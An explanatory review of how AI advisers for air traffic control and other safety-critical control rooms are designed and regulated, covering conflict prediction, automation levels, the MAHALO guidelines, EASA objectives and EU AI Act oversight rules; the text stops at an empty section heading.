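# Designing AI Advisers for Air Traffic Control and Other Safety-Critical Control Rooms

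## How controllers work and what an AI adviser adds

An AI adviser for a control room is a computer system that proposes actions to a human operator, who makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The operator may control air traffic, a nuclear plant, a power grid, a ship or a chemical works. Each proposal, such as a ten-degree right turn for one aircraft, is called an advisory, and the operator may accept, change or reject it. Designers must decide how the software learns to solve problems, whether it should solve them the way the individual operator would, how much of its reasoning to display, and what the operator can do with an advisory besides accept or reject it. Much of the research on these choices comes from air traffic control, and it is hard to follow without knowing something about a controller's daily work.

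### The en-route controller's task

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, each a block of airspace managed by a small team. En-route sectors cover the middle part of flights, away from the airports. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets one, two or three people work a sector and holds them responsible for it as a team. Under the FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities*, the radar controller talks to the pilots, while a radar associate plans ahead and speaks to neighbouring sectors. Both must keep aircraft separated, and the FAA does not divide their jobs absolutely.

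The controller's main instrument is a radar display, which shows each aircraft as a symbol with a label giving its call sign, altitude and other details. Flight progress strips, on paper or on a screen, record the plan for each flight and the instructions already given. Controllers issue clearances to tell pilots what heading, level, speed or route to fly. Pilots take time to respond and occasionally cannot comply.

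Controllers must keep aircraft apart by set distances called separation minima. En route, two aircraft must usually be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so a conflict is a predicted breach of both minima at once. The figures vary with height and radar coverage. The FAA's *Radar Separation* rules for en-route centres require 5 miles below 60,000 feet and 10 miles at or above that height, but allow 3 miles up to about 23,000 feet in designated areas with good surveillance. Below 60,000 feet, controllers must also keep aircraft at least 2.5 miles from the edge of the next radar sector, unless the two controllers have agreed otherwise.

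Before an aircraft leaves a sector, one controller hands it over to the next. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* rules require the first controller to complete the handover before the aircraft enters the new sector, and to resolve any potential conflicts in the old sector before sending the pilot to a new radio frequency. Once the handover has begun, the first controller needs the second's spoken approval to change the aircraft's path, altitude or speed. An adviser has to work within these rules. A turn that solves a conflict near a boundary may be useless if arranging it takes a phone call that the controller has no time to make.

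Training courses show what the profession counts as good work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-month basic course at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic services. Trainees control about 30 simulator exercises, and instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, which include resilience after a mistake. The safety standard is stricter than the required minimum separation between aircraft. Trainees learn to issue fail-safe clearances, which keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. If one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path, the trainee clears it to 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft and leaves the rest of the climb for later, because whether it would climb through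 in time depends on the wind and the pilot.

### Predicting a conflict

Whether two aircraft are in conflict depends on their closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance they will reach if both hold their course and speed. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. After a time t the relative position is r + vt, and the square of the distance between the aircraft is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². This is smallest where its rate of change is zero, which gives the time of closest approach and the distance at that time:

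t = −(r·v)/|v|²

d = |r + vt|

A negative t means that the aircraft have already passed their closest point and are moving apart.

Take two aircraft at the same level, with distances in nautical miles. A starts at (0, 0) and flies north. B starts at (40, 40) and flies west. Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. Then r = (40, 40) and v = (−8, −8), so r·v = −640 and |v|² = 128. The formulas give t = 5 minutes and d = 0, which is a collision.

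Now let A turn right by 10 degrees at once. Its velocity becomes about (1.39, 7.88), and v becomes (−9.39, −7.88). The closest approach comes after 4.6 minutes, when A passes behind B at 4.9 miles. That is just short of the minimum. Larger turns give more room, and delay takes it away again:

| Right turn by A | Closest approach if A turns at once | Closest approach if A turns two minutes later |
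|---|---|---|
| None | 0 miles | 0 miles |
| 10 degrees | 4.9 miles | 3.0 miles |
| 15 degrees | 7.4 miles | 4.4 miles |
| 20 degrees | 9.8 miles | 5.9 miles |

Immediate turns of 15 and 20 degrees are both legal, and controllers may well differ over which is better. The smaller turn adds less distance to A's route, while the larger one leaves more margin for a slow pilot or an unexpected wind and still works after a two-minute delay. A 15-degree turn to the left also produces 7.4 miles of separation, but A then crosses in front of B. The controller could also turn B instead, or change the level of either aircraft without changing the headings.

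An optimiser set to keep 5 miles of separation and minimise extra distance would turn A by just over 10 degrees. That turn would satisfy the formula, but an instructor would probably fail it. Carvell and colleagues found this problem when they tested two experimental AI agents on the NATS exercises in 2025. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, searches for efficient trajectories. Falcon never lost separation, but the instructors found several situations in which it had not ensured safety. Hawk also kept its aircraft apart, but its assessors counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents received an unsatisfactory grade for safety. After revisions, Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025, but its safety grade remained unsatisfactory.

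### From alerts to automatic action

Software can help with the conflict between A and B in several ways, and they leave very different amounts of work to the controller.

Many centres have a short-term conflict alert, a safety net that gives up to two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership. The alert draws attention to a danger, and the controller has to assess the situation and act. With two minutes left, A and B are about 23 miles apart, and A would have to turn about 26 degrees instantly to stay 5 miles clear of B.

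Prediction tools give controllers more time to act. *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes tools that look up to five to eight minutes ahead and check whether the present clearance will lead to a breach of separation. American en-route controllers have a planning tool that projects each flight from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks. Under the FAA's *Decision Support Tools* rules, the sector team evaluates each predicted conflict and decides how to resolve it. The team can enter a trial plan to check whether a clearance it is considering would cause a new conflict. The tool marks a predicted separation of 5 miles or less in red and one of 5 to about 12 miles in yellow, according to the FAA glossary entry reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*. On that scale, even the 20-degree turn would leave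 a yellow warning on the screen.

An advisory also recommends an action. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes a Spanish prototype that projects flights ten minutes ahead, shows the controller the time of closest approach and ranks possible clearances by how likely they are to solve the conflict. It suggests turns in steps of 10 degrees, so for aircraft A it could offer 10 or 20 degrees but not 15. With automatic action, the system itself sends the clearance to the aircraft, which removes the last human step. Carvell and colleagues know of no system in operation that automates the controller's decision, although SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* article mentions tactical tools that may suggest a heading.

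### Stages and levels of automation

Human factors researchers have a standard way to describe these differences, which is to split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*). Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For aircraft A and B, the radar system acquires the positions, a prediction tool analyses them by calculating the CPA, a person or a machine selects the turn, and a spoken instruction or a data link message delivers it.

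The decision stage has a ten-level scale that goes back to 1978 work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. The wording below follows the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an American expert review, and uses the conflict between A and B as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller finds the turn alone |
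| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen shows every safe heading |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists 15 and 20 degrees right |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen proposes 15 degrees right |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | One click sends the turn to A |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The turn goes out unless the controller stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The controller learns of the turn afterwards |
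| 8 | Informs the human only on request | The controller has to ask |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | The controller may never hear of the turn |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human | The controller has no part in it |

AI advisers belong mainly at levels 3 to 5. The solution space diagram, a display that marks the headings and speeds leading to a conflict, is closer to level 2. European planners use a coarser scale, which Valle and colleagues summarise. The human initiates every action at its levels 1 and 2 and shifts to monitoring at level 3.

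The National Research Council argued that the right level of automation depends on how uncertain and risky the consequences are. Software can safely take over the routine handover of an aircraft to the next sector, because the outcome is predictable. The council wanted less automation in choosing a clearance, because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. It judged controllers to be poor at watching for rare events, projecting several flight paths at once, seeing past their own expectations and holding details in memory, but very good at solving unusual problems when they have accurate information. That comparison dates from 1998, and software has improved greatly since. The advice to choose a level according to risk has held up better, because it depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and assumes little about the relative abilities of controllers and software.

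Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes human work as well as replacing parts of it. A prediction tool leaves the controller to find a solution, while an adviser proposes one for the controller to judge. Judging a solution can be quicker than finding one, but a controller who must work through the whole problem to check the answer gains very little.

### Other control rooms

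Operators in other industries already have this role, known as supervisory control, in which they monitor an automated process and intervene when needed. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) groups air traffic centres with nuclear plants and military control centres because in all of them teams watch complex, changing processes and decide on remedies under time pressure. Air traffic control currently fits this description only loosely, since a controller who gives every clearance personally is doing more than supervising. An adviser would bring the job closer to a plant operator's.

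Control rooms differ in ways that affect what an AI adviser can usefully offer. An en-route air traffic controller works alone or with one or two colleagues and has minutes to solve a conflict. Rules and agreements between sectors limit the options, but no manual specifies which turn to give an aircraft. In a nuclear plant, automatic systems shut the reactor down within seconds of a serious fault, and designers commonly try to give the crew tens of minutes before safety depends on their actions. Several licensed operators then work through written emergency procedures, so an adviser has to follow the procedure or justify departing from it. On a power grid, automatic relays isolate a damaged line almost instantly, and operators then have perhaps half an hour to rearrange the flow of power before another failure could overload the network. In process plants, a single operator often watches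 several units, and many disturbances develop over minutes or hours.

Applying findings from one of these industries to another therefore requires care. In the late 1990s, the National Academies reported that the effects of automation on airline crews had also appeared in process control, shipping and medicine, but that not all of them would apply to air traffic control.

### Terms for judging an adviser

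Researchers compare advisers by how well they fit the operator, how much they reveal and what they do to the operator's performance.

Strategic conformance is how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's. If a controller usually turns aircraft behind crossing traffic by a generous margin, an advisory to turn aircraft A 20 degrees right has high conformance and one to turn it 15 degrees left has low conformance, though both are legal. A personalised advisory is designed for high conformance.

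Transparency is how far the display lets the operator see what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. An explanation is narrower. It is a statement or picture that gives the reason for one advisory. Authors use these terms differently. The European aviation safety regulator EASA, as quoted by Theis and colleagues, uses "explainability" to mean understandable, relevant information on how an AI application reaches its results. The Spanish conflict prototype had no explainability component. It displayed the conflict it predicted, including the aircraft involved, the time of closest approach and a severity score, but did not show how its neural network had arrived at the turn.

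Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator has available. An adviser that finds solutions for controllers can reduce their workload, but it may also leave them with a poorer picture of the traffic.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume all is well because the system gives no warning, when other evidence shows otherwise. For example, a controller might accept a 10-degree turn for aircraft A even though the screen predicts a gap of 4.9 miles, or overlook two converging aircraft because no alert has sounded.

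## What the published guidelines and regulators ask for

The most detailed guidance on designing AI advisers for controllers is voluntary. In Europe, a research project has published twenty design guidelines, and the aviation regulator EASA has published objectives that it plans to turn into rules. Existing European law requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their systems, but it contains no human factors requirements for the design of controllers' equipment.

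### The MAHALO guidelines

The European project MAHALO (Modern ATM [air traffic management] via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) built a machine-learning system that solves conflicts between aircraft and tested it with about 35 controllers in two countries. The team wanted to know whether such a system should solve problems the way the controller does or make its reasoning clear to the controller. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) presents twenty numbered guidelines drawn from the trials, the controllers' comments and a series of workshops. Two concern machine-learning design, thirteen concern personalisation and five concern transparency. The paper covers two other categories, human-computer interaction and general advice, only in prose.

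The twenty numbered items include instructions, findings and research topics. Guideline 2.3 names a parameter to personalise, which a designer can act on directly. Guideline 2.6 is a finding that controllers are more likely to accept a system adapted to their preferences. Guideline 1.1 is a research topic, namely which models best balance those preferences against optimisation. None of the twenty sets a threshold, such as how many solved conflicts a model needs or how far an advisory may depart from a controller's habits.

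Under guideline 1.2, developers should collect a large amount of data over a long period, and under guideline 2.2 they should do this for each person the system will model. A rough calculation shows that this is a heavy demand. Suppose the separation a controller leaves in one type of crossing conflict varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 miles. To estimate the average to within half a mile with 95% confidence, a developer needs about (1.96 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 61 such conflicts. Climbing traffic and conflicts near a sector boundary would need separate samples if the controller treats them differently.

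Cocchioni and colleagues suggest adding synthetic, or generated, examples to the data. These can cover missing traffic patterns, but each example still needs a solution, and solutions generated by guessing a controller's preferences add no information about those preferences. The paper also recommends building the system at several levels of complexity, so that developers can fall back on a simpler version if the data run short. For example, they could replace a model that chooses the aircraft, the manoeuvre and the timing with one that chooses only the size of a turn.

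Although the project used machine learning to solve conflicts, Cocchioni and colleagues surprisingly advise that optimisation by machine learning seems better suited to planning across several sectors. They reason that controllers need a partner that behaves predictably, and that machine learning is less predictable than a conventional algorithm. However, a trained network whose parameters no longer change can give the same answer to the same traffic every time. The controller's difficulty is more likely to be that a small change in the traffic produces a quite different solution.

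### Personalised advice

Personalisation makes sense only if each controller is fairly consistent, so that there is a stable preference to learn, and if controllers differ enough that one model would not serve them all. Cocchioni and colleagues concluded that controllers met both conditions well enough to justify personalisation.

Guideline 2.3 recommends modelling the controller's preferred separation distance. For aircraft A, a personalised system would propose the 15-degree right turn to a controller who usually leaves about 7 miles and the 20-degree turn to one who usually leaves about 10. Other preferences are less dependable. According to guideline 2.5, some controllers care which aircraft is moved and others do not, and guideline 2.12 says the system should personalise only the aspects in which the operator is consistent over time. Guideline 2.7 reports that advisories modelled on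 the group average did not increase acceptance or agreement.

Item 2.4 makes the boldest claim, that a personalised system has less need to be transparent. In the trials, advisories seemed to help most when they matched the controller's preferences and came with little explanation, a combination the team had labelled "confusing" in advance. The conclusion depends on the system "doing the right thing". A controller who sees a familiar turn without any reasons cannot tell whether the system has allowed for aircraft A having to descend soon. Controllers accept familiar advisories more easily, but their usual solution may not suit the current traffic.

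Under 2.11, an advisory should arrive before the operator has decided how to act. Cocchioni and colleagues add that an operator can decide before acting. For example, a controller may settle on a turn for aircraft A while still talking to another pilot. If the system waits to see whether the controller issues a clearance, its advisory may arrive when the controller already has a plan and must then compare the two.

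Guideline 2.13 limits personalisation. A future system should look for the best solution, not only mimic the controller. It should adjust that solution to the individual's preferences where feasible and appropriate, and be able to explain why its answer is better when it goes against them. The paper also recommends checking personalised systems against performance targets, since a faithful copy of one controller may make the wider system less efficient. Guideline 2.10 calls for a safety risk assessment before any personalised application.

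These items leave the designer to decide which solution is best. That is easy when two safe turns differ only in the distance they add, but ambiguous when the designer has to weigh distance against safety margin. Cocchioni and colleagues would give the controller's preference more weight in ambiguous cases and where acceptance and trust are critical.

### Transparency and interaction

The MAHALO team considers explanations most necessary when the system's advice differs from what the operator would prefer, or when the operator does not understand it (guideline 3.1). To provide them, the team suggests ecological interface design, which displays the limits of the task and the solutions that remain possible (guideline 3.2). MAHALO used a solution space diagram. Controllers seemed to like it because it placed the advisory in the context of the conflict, and they could also use it to find their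 own solution.

Guideline 3.3 warns that more transparency may lower acceptance. The likely reason, given in 3.4, is that operators can better see how far an advisory departs from their own way of working. A controller who rejects an advised turn because the display shows too small a gap has used the display well, so lower acceptance counts against a transparent display only if the rejected advice was good.

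How much information an AI adviser should show depends on the time available. Cocchioni and colleagues doubt that a controller needs to understand a neural network as its developer does, and they expect a controller in a time-critical situation to want any workable solution. Showing the separation the advisory aims for would then be enough. They recommend letting controllers choose what to see and when. Guideline 3.5 goes further and calls for transparency tailored to the individual, which requires the AI to develop some understanding of its user.

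On interaction, the paper argues that nobody should have responsibility without authority. In MAHALO, controllers used an ordinary clearance menu to accept, nudge, change or reject an advisory, or to solve the conflict by moving a different aircraft. The team accepts that controllers will sometimes make an optimal advisory slightly worse, but considers the flexibility worth it. Under the general category, the paper adds that the best solution for a person also varies with stress, fatigue and physical state. The guidelines include no method for measuring any of these.

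### What ARTIMATION added

A sister project, ARTIMATION, tested visual explanations of conflict solutions on 21 controllers and students. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) combines the lessons from ARTIMATION and MAHALO into a list with three items on machine-learning design, ten on personalisation and seven on transparency.

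One new item covers the choice of parameters, since a developer who defines the optimal solution by added distance, for example, builds that preference into every advisory. The resulting advisories may be optimal in theory but poor in a particular sector. Another item recommends personalising the explanations too, because participants had rejected valid solutions that did not match their own strategy. The merged list also recommends transparency for tasks without time pressure, such as planning. Experts in the trial had doubted that the visual explanations would improve performance in conflict resolution.

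This last item is hard to reconcile with the advice to explain when human and system disagree. A controller who sees an unexpected advisory with two minutes left has good reason to want an explanation but little time to read it. Showing only the resulting separation partly solves this, since the controller can see that the turn will work but not why the system chose it.

The merged version is also more cautious on personalisation. It keeps the statement that personalised systems may need less transparency but drops the firmer claim that they do not require much. It also omits the finding against group advisories and proposes learning either from one controller or from a category of controllers with similar strategies. Learning from such a category could ease the shortage of data without averaging together people who work differently, though neither project's guidelines include evidence that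 it does.

The team presented the guidelines to EASA experts. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, the guidelines were more detailed than EASA's framework on what front-line operators need from an explanation. In 2023, the team was also in the early stages of applying them to a digital assistant for urban air traffic coordinators, to find out whether they apply to tasks other than conflict resolution.

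### Guidance for nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers reached some of the same questions earlier, from the side of the safety reviewer. O’Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, developed guidelines for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who examine the designs of control rooms. They described automation along six dimensions, reviewed research on how each affects operators, and derived general principles and then review guidelines. The guidelines cover seven topics:

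- automation displays
- interaction and control
- automation modes
- automation levels
- adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes with the situation
- error tolerance and failure management
- integration with the rest of the control room's interface

An adviser falls under what O'Hara and colleagues call response planning. Their example is a computerised procedure that reads plant data, works through the logic of each step and recommends a course of action. The operator should be able to redirect the automation, stop it and take over. As an exception, the automation may start an action by itself if people cannot perform it reliably in the time available, as with an emergency reactor shutdown.

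One of the published guidelines requires the display to represent both the automation and the parts of the plant it affects. For example, if a tank leaks, the water level stays constant as long as the automation can pump in enough water, so the operators may not know that anything is wrong. When the level falls, they have to work out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. The level alone would not tell them, but a display that also showed the pumping rate could reveal the leak early.

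The principles on trust are more demanding than MAHALO's. Operators should know when they can rely on the automation, when they must watch it more closely and when not to use it at all. To help them, the interface should show how reliable the automation is in each context. It should also give access to the automation's goals, progress, difficulties and reasoning, from status at a glance down to detailed data. None of the general principles calls for automation that solves problems in the individual operator's style, which is understandable in an industry where crews follow written procedures.

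O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged that many of the studies they reviewed used students performing simple tasks on desktop computers, and that research on interfaces for automation was scarce. They could not say how best to measure or display the reliability of a system that assesses situations and plans responses. Their guidance also predates today's machine learning, but the need to distinguish a fault in the adviser from a fault in the plant remains, since it arises with any kind of software.

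### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's main guidance is its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024). EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide decisions and actions between system and human.

| Level | Division of work | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system adds to the user's information | A conflict probe checks the intermediate levels of a climb |
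| 1B | The system helps the user to choose a decision or action | An arrival manager offers a better final approach sequence |
| 2A | The system helps with the user's goal under a fixed division of tasks, and may act | Conflict detection and resolution in air traffic management |
| 2B | The system and the user share a goal and can redivide tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot assists a single pilot |
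| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a human can override it | One person on the ground manages several drones |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Software controls a whole sector |

At Level 1, the user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while the user keeps full oversight and can override it. An adviser that proposes a turn for the controller to speak over the radio is at Level 1B. If one click on the advisory sends the turn to the aircraft, the system carries out the action, so the adviser could count as Level 2A. A designer who adds that button to save the controller a few seconds may have to meet more objectives. A more recent EASA paper on the scheme, for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, also includes a Level 0 for AI that processes information without direct contact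 with the user.

The concept paper matters more for controllers' equipment than for cockpits, because cockpits already have binding design rules. Certification specifications for large aeroplanes require a flight deck that helps crews avoid and manage errors, but EASA found no equivalent for air traffic management. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires the safety assessment of a change to cover its human elements, but only in terms of safety, not necessarily human factors. EASA refers developers to existing human performance methods from SESAR and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

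EASA also limits how critical a machine-learning component may be. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will at first exclude components that need either of the two highest software assurance levels in air traffic management. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, is allowed only at the lowest level listed. Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, to a later edition. MAHALO's conflict solver combined supervised and reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement-learning part had no detailed guidance from EASA in 2024.

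### EASA's objectives for explanation and teamwork

EASA expects systems at Level 1B and above to give the user explanations. Its objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 first require the developer to identify which outputs need explaining. Explanations must be clear, valid and relevant, where relevant means that the user can judge from the explanation whether the proposed action is appropriate. EASA suggests including the goal, the context the system considered, its usual way of reasoning, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. An explanation for aircraft A might read: "Passes 7 miles behind B; forecast wind included; longer route accepted for extra margin."

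An explanation's level of detail should depend on the user's expertise and trust and on the time available. A novice may need the full reasons, while an experienced controller in a hurry needs a concise version. Users should be able to request more detail and, where the system offers customisation, set the default level. In a time-critical situation, the system can give the explanation afterwards. EASA also counts training as a form of explanation, because a controller who already knows how the system works can interpret its advice without reading an explanation.

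Two further objectives deal with advice the system is not fit to give. Developers define the operating conditions the system is designed for and monitor whether it is still within them. EXP-18 requires procedures and training for how users should respond when that monitoring, or the system's own measure of confidence, indicates a problem. EXP-19 requires the system to inform the user of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. None of MAHALO's twenty items covers this, although a controller needs to know when a model is handling traffic unlike anything in its training data.

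The teamwork objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, mainly concern Level 2B and describe a system far more ambitious than current advisers. The system should maintain its own representation of the situation, share it with the user, notice when the user's strategy could be better and argue for an alternative. It must also handle a refusal. Under HF-07, it should detect poor decisions made under time pressure, possibly from signs of stress in the user's voice. EASA concedes that current technology may fall short of some of its objectives. A developer of a Level 1B adviser can treat the teamwork objectives as an indication of where the regulator is heading.

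### From guidance to rules in European aviation

EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but the agency can use it in individual approval projects. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that certification projects were already applying the earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. A developer may therefore have to follow the guidance in practice before it becomes a general rule.

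EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation site, reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and exclude systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service. It also reports that the clause on human-centred design includes explanations for the user, shared situation awareness and error management. Comments on the notice were due by 10 February 2026.

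The first proposal is generic. EASA planned a second one for 2026 to connect it to the existing regulations for each part of aviation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The second proposal matters most for AI advisers for controllers, because it would attach the specifications to the rules for air traffic services. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work and did not mention a second.

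EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems. The conference paper is also stricter about oversight than earlier documents. It states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

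### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but Article 14 does not prescribe a display or a kind of explanation.

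The EU AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. Whether an adviser for grid operators is a safety component depends on what it does. The case is strong for software that proposes how to relieve an overloaded line before equipment fails, and weaker for software that only looks for cheaper generation. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that the European Commission drafted guidance on such classifications and invited comments until 23 June 2026.

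For aviation, Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the basic European aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI. The human oversight requirement in Article 14 therefore reaches a controller's adviser only through EASA's rulemaking. Until those rules exist, a power grid adviser can be subject to a legal duty of human oversight that does not apply to a controller's adviser.

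The Act's timetable is less settled than its requirements. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as electricity, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates were no longer safe to plan around.

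### Other regulators and the force of each document

American and British aviation regulators have published strategies for AI rather than design rules for advisers. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service, and it favours introducing AI step by step. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also set out its strategy for regulating AI in 2024. Older FAA guidance deals more directly with the controller's display. The agency revised its human factors design guide in 2002 to cover automation, and O'Hara and colleagues singled it out as an exception among standards that had little to offer on automation.

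The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a strategic plan for AI in 2023 that sets out levels of autonomy, from software that offers insight to autonomous operation. In 2024 it published a paper with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators on what developers should consider. Neither document adds binding requirements for the design of AI advisers for operators. A reactor's licence conditions and safety reviews still apply to whatever its owner installs.

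| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| MAHALO and merged guidelines, 2023 | Research advice |
| Nuclear interface guidance by O’Hara and colleagues, 2010 | Advice for safety reviewers |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02, March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Draft, comments due by August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposed specifications, comments due by February 2026 |
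| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Binding duty to assess the safety of changes, with no human factors design standard |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law for high-risk systems such as those in electricity, subject to the application dates; reaches aviation through later rules |

### Where the documents conflict

All these documents let the operator overrule an adviser, and those that discuss urgent situations recommend little or no explanation during them. They differ on how much to explain advice that the operator already likes. MAHALO's guideline 2.4 would let a designer explain such advice less. EASA partly allows this, because the developer decides which outputs need explaining and a trusting user may accept fewer details. But to meet EASA's test, an explanation must still let the user judge whether the action is appropriate, and a turn is not safe just because it resembles what the user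 usually does. A short display of the predicted separation and any known restrictions would mostly satisfy both sets of guidance and take little time to read.

Several MAHALO guidelines treat higher acceptance as a benefit of personalisation. But O'Hara and colleagues want trust to rise and fall with the automation's reliability, and the AI Act calls for operators to stay alert to automation bias. By either of these standards, personalisation that leads controllers to accept more advisories is an improvement only if they still reject the bad ones. A developer would therefore have to measure both overall acceptance and the rejection of bad advisories.

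MAHALO's guideline 2.11 and EASA's teamwork objectives also differ on timing. Guideline 2.11 calls for advice to arrive before the operator has decided. EASA's HF-05 and HF-07 describe a system that monitors what the operator is doing and intervenes when it finds a better option or predicts a poor decision. One system could do both if it gave routine advice early and interrupted later only for serious problems. It would then need a threshold for "serious", which EASA's objectives do not provide.

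Personalised solutions are the feature with the least support outside MAHALO and ARTIMATION. EASA would let users adjust how much explanation they see, which is a much smaller change than altering the advice itself. Personalised solutions may also be hard to approve, because EASA expects developers to show that a trained model performs adequately on data it has not seen, and a centre with 200 controllers could end up with 200 models to test. A single model with an adjustable target separation, as guideline 2.3 suggests, would be easier to test, because the developer could check it across the range of permitted settings before any controller used it.

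## The theories behind personalised and transparent advice

Three theories underlie the guidance on personalisation and transparency. Strategic conformance is the idea that people accept advice resembling their own solution. Agent transparency is the idea that operators decide better when a system shows its goals, its reasons and the outcome it expects. Ecological interface design is the idea that a display should show the limits of the problem so operators can judge any solution themselves. The theories differ on whether operators should accept more advice from a transparent system.

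### The argument for strategic conformance

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn developed the idea of strategic conformance in MUFASA, the research project that preceded MAHALO. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) begins with tools that controllers rejected or used for something else. Controllers found that URET, an American conflict prediction tool, often warned them of conflicts they had already seen. They used it instead to replace flight strips and amend routes.

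Westin attributes part of the resistance to a mismatch between how people and software solve problems. Algorithms are usually designed to find the best solution by a fixed measure, such as the least added distance, whereas controllers look for one that is good enough and needs little further attention. For aircraft A and B, international right-of-way rules require A to give way, because B is on its right. Many controllers would ignore those rules and turn one aircraft behind the other. Others would turn both slightly, so neither takes the whole detour. If A and B each turn right by 7.5 degrees, they pass 7.4 miles apart, the same distance as when A alone turns 15 degrees.

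The theory behind personalised advice mainly concerns new tools. Operators learn to trust a system by using it, but they may refuse to use one they do not yet trust. To address this problem, Westin draws on research into how innovations spread, which found that people adopt a new technology more readily when it fits their values, needs and experience. An adviser that solves conflicts as the controller does would fit in this way. The controller would also recognise its solutions and spend less effort working out the reasons for them.

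Conformance can mean matching the controller's solution or the strategy behind it, and different strategies can produce the same turn. Westin expects matching the solution to help most when no objective standard identifies the best answer. When such a standard exists, he expects matching the strategy to help more, because software can apply the controller's own criteria more consistently than the controller can.

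The theory predicts that controllers will accept personalised advisories more often, agree with them more and respond to them faster. The effect should be largest when the tool is new and the users are experts with settled habits. Any gain in overall performance would come from controllers using a tool they would otherwise ignore, since Westin does not predict better solutions. In MUFASA's main simulator test, published in 2014, controllers did accept disguised replays of their own solutions more often than colleagues' solutions, though they disagreed with their own in about a quarter of cases.

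### Objections to matching the controller

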